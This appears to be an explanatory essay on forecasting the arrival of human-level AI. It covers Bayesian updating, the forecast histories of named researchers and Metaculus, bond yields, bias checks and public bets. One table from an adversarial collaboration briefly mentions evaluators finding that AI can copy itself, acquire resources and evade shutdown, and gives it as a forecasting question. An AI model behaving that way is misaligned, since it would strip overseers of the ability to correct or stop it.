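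Shirazi's results favour specific corrections. Corrections based on experts' errors in the same case study improved an average of 77% of the estimates across 28 cases. A generic correction, based on errors from every field, improved only 50% to 52%, depending on how Shirazi summarised the result. The median ratio of estimate to truth across all fields was 1.0, so experts in general had no strong tendency to overestimate or underestimate that a generic correction could remove. A particular group's record of forecasting AI is therefore a much stronger reason to move an AI date than the general claim that experts are too optimistic.

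Nora can also go wrong by discounting an argument she could check. Suppose the enthusiast says that AI can now complete tasks that take a person two hours, that this length doubles every five months, and that HLMI will arrive when it reaches 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. That is about ten doublings, or 50 months. These figures are invented, but she could look up the starting length and the doubling time and check the arithmetic. If the doubling time turns out to be seven months, the answer becomes 70 months, however enthusiastic he is.

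AI Impacts expects selection bias only to the extent that predictions rest on personal judgement rather than on explicit procedures that others can verify. Most AI predictions rest heavily on judgement. The enthusiast relies on it when he equates 2,000-hour tasks with HLMI, and perhaps also when he chooses this trend over a slower one, so those are the steps where his bias matters. If ten people repeat the argument, Nora needs to check it only once.

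The last mistake is to choose the discount after hearing the forecast. If "four years" sounds absurd to Nora, she could decide that enthusiasts state only a fifth of the true wait and correct the forecast to 20 years, which is already her median. Her median would stay the same, but the formula would still narrow her log spread from 1.0 to 0.67. She would become more confident in her estimate because of a forecast that disagreed with it.

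Under Bayes' rule, a surprising forecast slightly changes her opinion of its source. When ten enthusiasts say "four years", the model lowers her estimate of their typical forecast from 50% of the true wait to about 44%. The 9.5-year median already includes that change, so she shouldn't adjust for it again.

Someone correcting a forecast can avoid letting her own starting estimate determine the discount by writing down the bias, its spread and the noise for each kind of source before she asks for a date. She should then apply them to every answer, including one she likes. Otherwise she might double an enthusiast's "four years" but accept his "twenty" as a sign that he has finally become sensible.

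## Revising the estimate as time passes and evidence arrives

After correcting the enthusiast's forecast, Nora has a median wait for HLMI of 12 years from January 2027, which puts her median date at January 2039, with a log spread of 0.67 on the wait. She will have to revise that date even if she never hears another forecast, because every year without HLMI rules out some of the dates she thought possible.

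### Three years with no arrival

Nora gives HLMI a 2% chance of arriving by January 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, she drops that 2% and scales up the other 98% to make 100%. Her new median is 12.2 years after January 2027, so three years of waiting move it only about ten weeks later.

If the enthusiast who said "four years" has the same log spread, he gave HLMI a 33% chance of arriving in those three years. He therefore has much more probability to move to later years, and his median moves 1.3 years later. The table shows how both forecasters' medians change if HLMI still does not arrive and nothing else changes their minds.

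| Years since January 2027 | Nora's median wait | Of which still to come | Enthusiast's median wait | Of which still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 18.9 | 6.9 | 14.8 | 2.8 |

From 2030 to 2039 the enthusiast would keep saying that HLMI was two or three years away. He would be applying Bayes' rule correctly every year, even though he would seem to be refusing to learn. Any mistake would be in his starting estimate, which gave only a 5% chance that the wait would last beyond 2039.

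So a receding date suggests bias only when it recedes further than the passing of time explains and no bad news accounts for the rest. If Nora still said "12 years" in January 2030, her date would have moved by three years. The passing of time would explain 0.2 of those years, and she would need a reason for the other 2.8. It is also a bad sign if a forecaster's dates keep passing on many unrelated questions, since bad luck may explain one outcome that had a 5% chance but probably doesn't explain several.

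The probability that an event will happen by a fixed date should usually fall as time passes without it. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* calculates how far. In its simplest model, the event is equally likely to happen at any moment, given that it hasn't happened yet. Nora's 39% chance of HLMI by January 2037 would then fall to 29% after three years without HLMI. On her own curve it falls only to 38%, because she thought HLMI was very unlikely to arrive in those years.

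Meanwhile, her chance of HLMI within the *next* ten years rises from 39% to 54%. Someone could quote the first change to argue that Nora was losing faith, or the second to argue that she was getting excited.

Waiting can also make a forecaster less sure of the date. An author at the AI Futures Project, asked whether another year of data would narrow the project's forecasts, said that it should on average, but that the range might widen if AI came to look further away. The enthusiast's forecast widens in this way, with its middle half spanning 3.7 years at the start and 4.8 years after twelve years of waiting.

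### A milestone that could go either way

Nora can also learn from results as they arrive. In January 2027 she picks a test that AI systems will take that year, such as running a month-long research project without help. She thinks a system has a 60% chance of passing if HLMI is less than eight years away, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Her estimate gives a 27% chance (27.3% before rounding) that HLMI is that near.

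Out of 1,000 possible futures, HLMI arrives within eight years in 273. A system passes the test in 164 of those and in 218 of the other 727. If a system passes, the chance that HLMI arrives within eight years is 164 out of 382, or 43%. If no system passes, the chance is 109 out of 618, or 18%.

Before the test, Nora can average the two answers, weighting each by how likely she is to end up with it:

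0.382 × 42.9% + 0.618 × 17.6% = 27.3%

The average is the probability she started with. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the general rule, where H is the claim and E the evidence:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* notes that the rule is also called the law of total expectation. It means that nobody can plan to become more confident on average by looking at evidence. If Nora expected the test to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already.

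### Knowing which way an estimate will move

A rational forecaster can sometimes predict the likely direction of her next revision, though people often assume she can't. Nora has a 62% chance of revising downwards after the test, but the less likely upward move is larger, so her expected revision is zero.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. She is 99% sure that her confidence will rise, but she can't raise it in advance, because the likely gain of one point is offset by a 1% chance of losing all 99.

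Carlsmith derives a limit on how much forecasters should expect their estimates to rise. The chance that a probability will ever grow x-fold can't exceed 1/x. Someone who gives HLMI a 1% chance of arriving by 2035 can therefore see at most a one-in-ten chance of her estimate ever reaching 10%, because otherwise her expected future estimate would be above 1%. Carlsmith was writing about the risk of catastrophe from AI, but the limit also applies to dates. A sceptic can apply it by asking what the next few AI systems would have to do to raise her estimate to 10%, and how surprised she would be if they did it.

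He thinks he broke the rule himself. He had expected language models to improve quickly, and they did, but when he tried the latest ones he still felt that something had changed. He had not fully believed his own forecast. Evidence that someone expected can still change her estimate a little, as long as she wasn't certain of it. If Nora's test had a 95% chance of success if HLMI was near and a 90% chance if it wasn't, a pass would raise her estimate only from 27% to 28%, however impressive the system looked.

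### Checking a record for drift

Yudkowsky has also said that people who keep revising in the same direction are poor Bayesians, and that a sane person's estimates should wander at random. Lewis (2023) disagrees in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. Someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning should expect the next piece of news to favour that candidate more often than not. Good news might raise the estimate to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely, the average is still 60%, but the forecasts would often climb steadily.

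The same holds for dates, because waiting times have long tails. Conservation of expected evidence applies to probabilities and averages, but a median can drift predictably, as Nora's does. So someone who wants to test herself should record the probability of a fixed claim, such as "HLMI by January 2035", as well as her median.

A single forecast can't show whether someone revises well, because even a well-made forecast of HLMI by 2035 may fall a little every year until it reaches zero if HLMI doesn't come. Lewis recommends checking calibration over many questions. Things given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time, whether the 80% was a first guess or a tenth revision. If someone's first forecasts are well calibrated but her later ones are increasingly underconfident, she is probably revising too slowly. She can also check whether a rise in one quarter tends to be followed by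 another in the next, since on average the last revision shouldn't predict the size of the next one. As with Kurzweil's linked predictions, estimates that all depend on the same advance should count as one.

Lewis also warns against judging forecasters by whether other people's opinions move towards theirs, because this test flatters bold forecasters. Suppose a crowd correctly gives ten events a 90% chance each, a bolder forecaster gives each 99%, and nine happen. The crowd ends up moving towards the bold forecaster nine times out of ten, which makes the bold forecaster look prescient. But on the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between forecasts and results, the bold forecaster gets 0.196 and the crowd 0.180, and lower is better. For the same reason, the movement of opinion towards Kurzweil doesn't show how good a forecaster he is. In October 2025, forecasters gave an 85%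 chance that an AI would pass the test in his bet before 2030, on a question listed beside Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022).

### Two forecasters who kept a record

Few people publish enough old estimates for anyone to run these checks, but Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland do. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their medians for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians then moved a year and a half earlier, so the April 2026 figures below are the previous medians minus a year and a half.

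| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's estimate of 2060 allowed for bias and selection among people in AI and AI safety. He then moved his estimate earlier five times in a row. In 2022 he said he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and in late 2024 he cited a forecasting model and higher scores than he had expected on research tasks. He remembers a weaker reason for the mid-2024 change, that he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Unless they had evidence he lacked, he was absorbing the bias he had once corrected for.

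Carlsmith's limit gives a rough idea of how surprising this was. In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI, a somewhat different target, a little over a 10% chance by 2036. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, so his probability of AGI by 2036 was above 50%. If the targets are close enough to compare, in 2021 he should have given at most about a one-in-five chance to a fivefold rise. Such a rise is unusual but not strong evidence of a mistake, and we can't yet tell which estimate was better because AGI hasn't arrived.

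During 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to the end of 2030, a delay of about three and a half years. If his forecast had the same log spread as Nora's, a year without AGI would account for only 0.2 years of that delay. He attributed the first change mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between mastering benchmarks and automating real work, though he suspected that a slowdown in pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, had already shaped his intuitions. In November he said events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. For his own change, Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down.

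In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction and shortened their timelines. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project cited METR's revised time horizons, results from new models, and a shorter estimate of the horizon's doubling time, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to four. It also mentioned the popularity of coding agents, and gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting automation soon.

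One reason for the change was that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, but he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, which is a large part of the total change. He may have been right to cut it, but this was a judgement, and nobody can look up the correct requirement as they can a test score.

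The group's August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo became more confident because three ways of extrapolating to an automated coder gave nearly the same date. He chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified model before setting some of his inputs.

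Since the start of 2025, these forecasts have moved in both directions, usually for stated reasons, which is better than a date that slips every year with a new excuse. Small changes still deserve little attention, because they can come from further thought alone, without new evidence. Another forecaster, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, first placed himself between the two men, then looked at his numbers again and found that he was close to Lifland.

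### What moved the crowd

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and see the community's combined answer. One of its questions asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. According to The Decoder, a single system must do such things as solve the mathematics section of a college entrance exam from images and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another question asks about the first "general" AI, which forecasters expect later. These are the medians at various times:

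| When recorded | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The February 2025 figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the March 2026 figure from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. In the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. The passing of time could explain the whole shift, even if forecasters did not lose confidence.

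In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% chance of arrival before 9 January 2026, a median of April 2027 and a 75% chance by June 2030. When January passed without an arrival, forecasters should have removed the first 25% and scaled the remaining probability up to 100%. The new median would then be the date that previously had a 62.5% chance of arrival by then, halfway in probability between April 2027 and June 2030. Drawing the cumulative probability as a straight line between those dates gives November 2028, and a curve that flattens out gives a date some months earlier. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, about what forecasters would have reached if the only new evidence had been that the system had not yet arrived.

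When time passes without an arrival, the median can only move later, so this can't explain the drop of about a year by October 2026. Metaculus gives no reason for the drop, and the closest it comes is a list of "key factors" that users propose and vote on. In October 2025, the list included export controls and delays in connecting data centres to the grid, but the factors with the most votes were a war over Taiwan and a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna. Some of the drop may also be due to forecasters joining and leaving.

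The October 2026 forecast for weakly general AI had a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, so the crowd was still giving a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may think that a qualifying system exists and hasn't been recognised. Others have probably not updated their answers, in which case the published median is too early.

### Counting only the good news

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people generally respond more to good news than to bad, but the effect of such a bias on a timeline is easy to calculate. Suppose Nora follows five milestones like her first, each with a 60% chance of success if HLMI is less than eight years away and a 30% chance if it isn't. Two succeed and three fail. She assumes that the results are independent once she knows whether HLMI is near.

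| Results that the forecaster counts | Chance of HLMI within eight years |
|---|---|
| Successes only | 60% |
| All five | 22% |
| Failures only | 7% |

Someone who counts every success as evidence but ignores every delay more than doubles the starting estimate of 27%, when the results should have lowered it. A sceptic who dismisses successes as hype makes the opposite mistake, and their two estimates end up 53 percentage points apart after the same five results.

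Each excuse may be reasonable on its own. A test can fail because of a chip shortage, for example, which is only weak evidence about HLMI. But excusing a failure also limits how much a success can raise the estimate. If Nora decides that a failure should lower her estimate only to 25%, and still thinks success has a 38% chance, then a success can raise it only to 31%, not to 43% as before.

Yudkowsky illustrates the extreme case of treating all evidence as confirmation with the priest Friedrich Spee, who in 1631 described the logic of witch trials. An evil life proved the accused guilty, and so did a good one, since witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. An AI enthusiast reasons the same way if they take a record benchmark score as a sign that AI is near and a poor score as a sign that companies are hiding their best systems. Carlsmith once heard someone worried about AI say that he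 would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort.

The simplest protection is for Nora to write down both probabilities, the 60% and the 30%, before she knows the result. She then has to treat a failure as she said she would, or admit that she has changed her mind about the test.

### When the question changes

A forecaster can also avoid a missed date by redefining what he predicted. Someone who predicted HLMI by 2027 might say in 2028 that it has arrived "for programming", or that he only ever meant a system that could converse well. Sceptics can do the reverse and stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it.

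Changing what a forecast predicts makes estimates harder to compare, even when the change is honest. Kokotajlo's 2030 estimate from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", while one of his 2027 estimates was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. His newest dates are also subject to the AI Futures Project's condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

A forecast can appear to move later when only the reported statistic has changed. In early 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction. He had, but the AI Futures Project complained that the articles exaggerated the change by comparing its old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median. The two can be far apart on a skewed curve. Nora's mode is 7.7 years and her median is 12, so a reporter who quoted the first in January and the second in February would announce a delay of about four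 years, even though her forecast hadn't changed.

If Nora wants to redefine the event she is forecasting, she should estimate a date under both the old and new definitions on the same day. The difference between the two dates is the effect of the new definition, and any later movement in either date is a change of mind. She should also keep the old forecast open until it succeeds or fails, even if the question no longer interests her.

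## Testing the belief against independent and contrary evidence

Bayes' rule doesn't test the quality of Nora's information, so she can apply it correctly and still get a wrong answer. This can happen if her sources all read the same essays, or if she accepts the results she likes and looks for flaws only in the rest. She can check for both problems, first in her sources and then in her own reasoning. Some methods for doing this have good experimental support, but others, including the popular premortem, have less than their reputation suggests.

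### Who has been talking to whom

Nora can write down, for each forecast, who employs the forecaster, who paid for the work, which data it uses and which other forecasts it cites. She will soon find overlaps. Davidson's report on priors and Muehlhauser's on the history of AI hype were both for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky helped run it, and Cotra worked there when she built her brain-based model. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel.

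Colleagues can share a mistake, just as the ten enthusiasts could. To find shared mistakes, Nora can ask which other forecasts she would have to reconsider if one source proved unreliable. For example, if METR's time horizons were badly off, the AI Futures Project's dates would be in doubt too.

She should also ask whether people answered before or after talking to one another. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament worked in teams. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. The superforecasters' final median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters had read one another's arguments by the end, so their closer agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been at the start. Only nine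 AI experts gave dates, so one or two people may account for their growing disagreement.

### What bond investors expect

Nora also needs evidence from people who have no particular interest in AI. Bond investors are a good example, because they lose money if they misjudge the economy, whatever they think of AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay, and later in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon.

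People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. In both cases they would lend less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. The simplest version of the theory is:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate, and σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. The term ρ measures how much less people value the future than the present, and includes the chance of dying. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

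At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%, and none of the real rates that Chow and his co-authors examined had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors firmly rejected the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. Those rates are now old, so using this check today requires current yields on inflation-linked bonds.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Fear of extinction should lower them, and the prospect of rapid growth has mixed effects, because it raises expected profits but also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today.

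How much interest rates should rise depends on how likely investors think transformation is. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, consider futures in which a bond payment is worthless, either because everyone is dead or because everyone already has all they want. If such a future has a 10% chance of arriving before the bond pays out, the bond's price should fall by about 10%. The table gives a rough calculation of the effect on a bond that would otherwise yield 2%.

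| Chance of either extreme before the bond pays out | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 3.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 7.3 points | 2.4 points |

A seven-point rise would be impossible to miss, so ordinary interest rates are good evidence that investors don't think either extreme is likely within ten years. A rise of 0.4 points could easily come from government borrowing or an ageing population, so low rates are compatible with investors seeing a 10% chance of an extreme outcome within thirty years.

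The argument also concerns transformation, not just the arrival of HLMI. Nora gives HLMI a 39% chance of arriving by January 2037. If she expects half of those arrivals to lead to an extreme outcome by the same date, and investors agree, the ten-year yield should be about 2.2 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. If it clearly isn't, investors disagree with her either about when HLMI will arrive or about how quickly it will change the economy, and the yield alone can't show which.

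### Objections to reading timelines from interest rates

People seem to save less when they expect shorter lives. Chow and his co-authors cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both cases involve individual risks with a clear medical basis, so they don't show that investors would respond the same way to an argument about superintelligence.

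Another objection is that AI might enrich only a few people, leaving everyone else with good reason to save. Chow and his co-authors reply that rich people's decisions matter most for asset prices, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit most of the economy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth takes different forms. It can bring new products as well as more of the old ones, and someone who expected to be able to buy an extra fifty years of healthy life in 2045 might start saving for it today.

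Uncertainty can also lower interest rates. A worker who thinks AI might make her rich or put her out of work may save more in case she loses her job.

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell, which the simple theory doesn't predict. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that seemed to be good news about the pace of AI.

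On the simplest reading, the average release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. That would be an odd response to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including that AI gains go to wealthy people who save a lot. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, discusses the same puzzle. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Kung's explanation is that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.

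*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

These results suggest that investors pay attention to AI. But economists disagree about what a fall in yields means, so a move in yields after a release isn't a good reason for Nora to change her date. The results also aren't fully independent of AI forecasters, because Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news if it moved Metaculus' median date for general AI earlier.

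The level of interest rates is more useful than these movements, but investors could be wrong. Chow and his co-authors accept this, and point out that if the market is mistaken, anyone sure of short timelines could profit by borrowing cheaply now or betting on rising rates. Someone who expects extinction has less reason to make that bet, because they would have no time to spend the winnings.

### Productivity statistics

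Government statistics on output per hour of work don't rely on anyone's opinions about AI. If AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. This makes the figures a good check on claims about what AI has already done, though they are a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive.

Suppose AI makes people 20% more productive at tasks that take up 5% of all working time. Output per hour then rises by about 0.8%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

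New technologies can also take years to affect productivity figures. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Flat productivity should make Nora doubt a claim that AI has already doubled most people's output, but it should hardly change her probability of HLMI in the 2030s.

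### Judging evidence by its conclusion

Even independent evidence is of little use to someone who accepts it only when it suits them. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested for this bias in 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read two studies, both invented by the researchers, on whether the death penalty deters murder.

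One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half of the students, the before-and-after study found that the death penalty deterred murder and the comparison of neighbours found that it didn't. For the rest, the researchers swapped the results. So if students preferred whichever study agreed with them, the quality of its method could not explain their preference.

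Both sides rated the study that supported their own view as better conducted and more convincing. They also said that the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views.

The second finding is less secure than the first because it relied on the students' own reports of how much their views had changed. Later researchers who compared people's views before and after reading evidence often found no such strengthening. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found none in three large survey experiments. So people may judge evidence unfairly and still shift their views slightly toward what it supports.

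In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment with two possible remedies. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which didn't help. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had produced the opposite result. This instruction, known as "consider the opposite", largely removed the bias.

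Readers can check for bias by asking whether they would judge a study the same way if it had found the opposite. In one trial, AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. An AI enthusiast who dismisses the trial because it had only 16 developers should ask whether he would have dismissed it if they had become 19% faster. A sceptic who thinks the trial is decisive should ask whether she would have accepted that opposite result as proof that AI speeds up programming. Both could also rate the trial's method before looking at its result.

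It can be fair to examine a surprising result more closely. Someone with good reasons to expect one result should suspect a mistake when a study finds another. But her starting estimate already includes those reasons, so she counts them twice if she also lowers her opinion of the method just because she dislikes the result.

### Imagining that the forecast has failed

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it, based on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. But that study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct.

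In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the method more directly by asking 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways, such as listing pros and cons. This is useful if people start out overconfident, but the experiment couldn't show whether their new level of confidence was more accurate, because no one carried out the plan.

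A premortem in only one direction would probably add a new bias to an AI forecast. If Nora imagines that it is 2060 and HLMI hasn't arrived, she may think of failed chip factories and methods that stopped improving, and then move her date later. So she should also imagine that HLMI arrived in 2030 and explain what she missed. One story may be much easier to write only because she has read more like it. She should change her estimate only if an explanation includes something she had left out and can assign a probability to.

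### Eight weeks with the other side

A forecaster can ask someone who believes the opposing case to explain it, rather than trying to imagine it. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one about AI in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it in detail.

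Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. Another eleven, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, were concerned about one. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

Over eight weeks, the two sides debated online and met for one-to-one calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

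Both groups' forecasts barely changed. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall may not have been due to the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

The two sides were much closer on whether powerful AI would be built. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median forecast of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

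Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might explain the disagreement. These are some of their median forecasts:

| Outcome by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
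| AI writes published review articles and top-ten apps without help | 20% | 5% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% |

The sceptics were more optimistic than the concerned group about AI's mathematical ability, so they weren't giving low numbers for everything. Of the questions in the table, the two groups disagreed most about mandatory testing, but the answer to that question would not have changed the median participant's view of the risk in either group.

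A better question was whether the evaluators would make their finding. If they did, the median sceptic would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. For each side, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether its own trusted peers would change their minds. Relying on peers may be sensible, since they might notice new evidence first, but it also means that the views within each side are not independent.

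Longer debates with prizes haven't worked much better. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views during the four-month 2022 tournament. The method may be more useful for clarifying disagreements than for ending them. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

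Nora can do a small version of this with one person whose forecast date is far from hers. Each should summarise the other's case until the other accepts the summary. Then they should look for an event in the next year or two to which they give different probabilities, and write down how far each would move their date if it happened.

She can also check her forecasts alone by asking herself the same question in different ways. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The two questions were worded differently, and the respondents apparently didn't notice the conflict.

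### What three bets can settle

A bet requires both sides to agree on what would prove them wrong, and gives them a reason not to exaggerate. The odds are also some evidence of how confident each side is. Someone who risks $200 to win $100 should think she has at least a two-in-three chance of winning, unless she is betting for publicity.

The terms of Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor show how much detail "passing the Turing test" leaves out. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) requires three judges to each hold two-hour text conversations with a computer and three people. The computer may invent a life story, and it must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of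 2029.

In October 2025, 525 forecasters on Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet (Barnett, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). At the same time, a smaller group forecasting a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test" had a median of May 2029, which implies only a little over a 50% chance by the end of that year. The forecasts differ either because the details of the tests matter a great deal or because the two groups disagree.

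If Kurzweil wins the bet, he will have been right about conversation by text. Kapor could still be right that machines lack many human abilities, and a computer that passed the test might be unable to run a company or repair a roof. A win would also be one success for a forecaster with many failures, so his other dates should still be corrected.

The second bet, made for reputation rather than money, was on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether AI would advance in sudden jumps or more gradually, and in late 2021 they looked for a prediction on which their views would differ. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

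AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. The likelihood ratio was 16% / 8%, or 2, so someone who had thought the two men's general views equally likely should move to 67% for Yudkowsky's. Had AI failed, the ratio would have been 92% / 84% in Christiano's favour, moving that person to only 52% for Christiano's view. The result therefore modestly supported Yudkowsky's view on sudden progress. It gave stronger evidence about dates, since both men had thought a gold medal unlikely by then.

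In 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected advanced AI very soon. They listed milestones they thought short timelines implied, including high scores on the MMLU and MATH benchmarks, an Olympiad gold medal and a robot that could reliably do the dishes. Two people took the bet against Barnett. He conceded in March 2023, well before the deadline, because he thought he would probably lose and that any win would be on a technicality.

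Barnett's concession showed that he had expected some milestones too late, but not that HLMI was near. The bet still worked as a test because he learned from it early and said so. Bettors who wait for the deadline and then argue about the wording learn much less.

### Sceptics with dates of their own

Sceptics deserve the same treatment as Kurzweil, but few give dates that anyone can check. One exception is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who on 1 January 2018 published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050, and has published a scorecard each January since.

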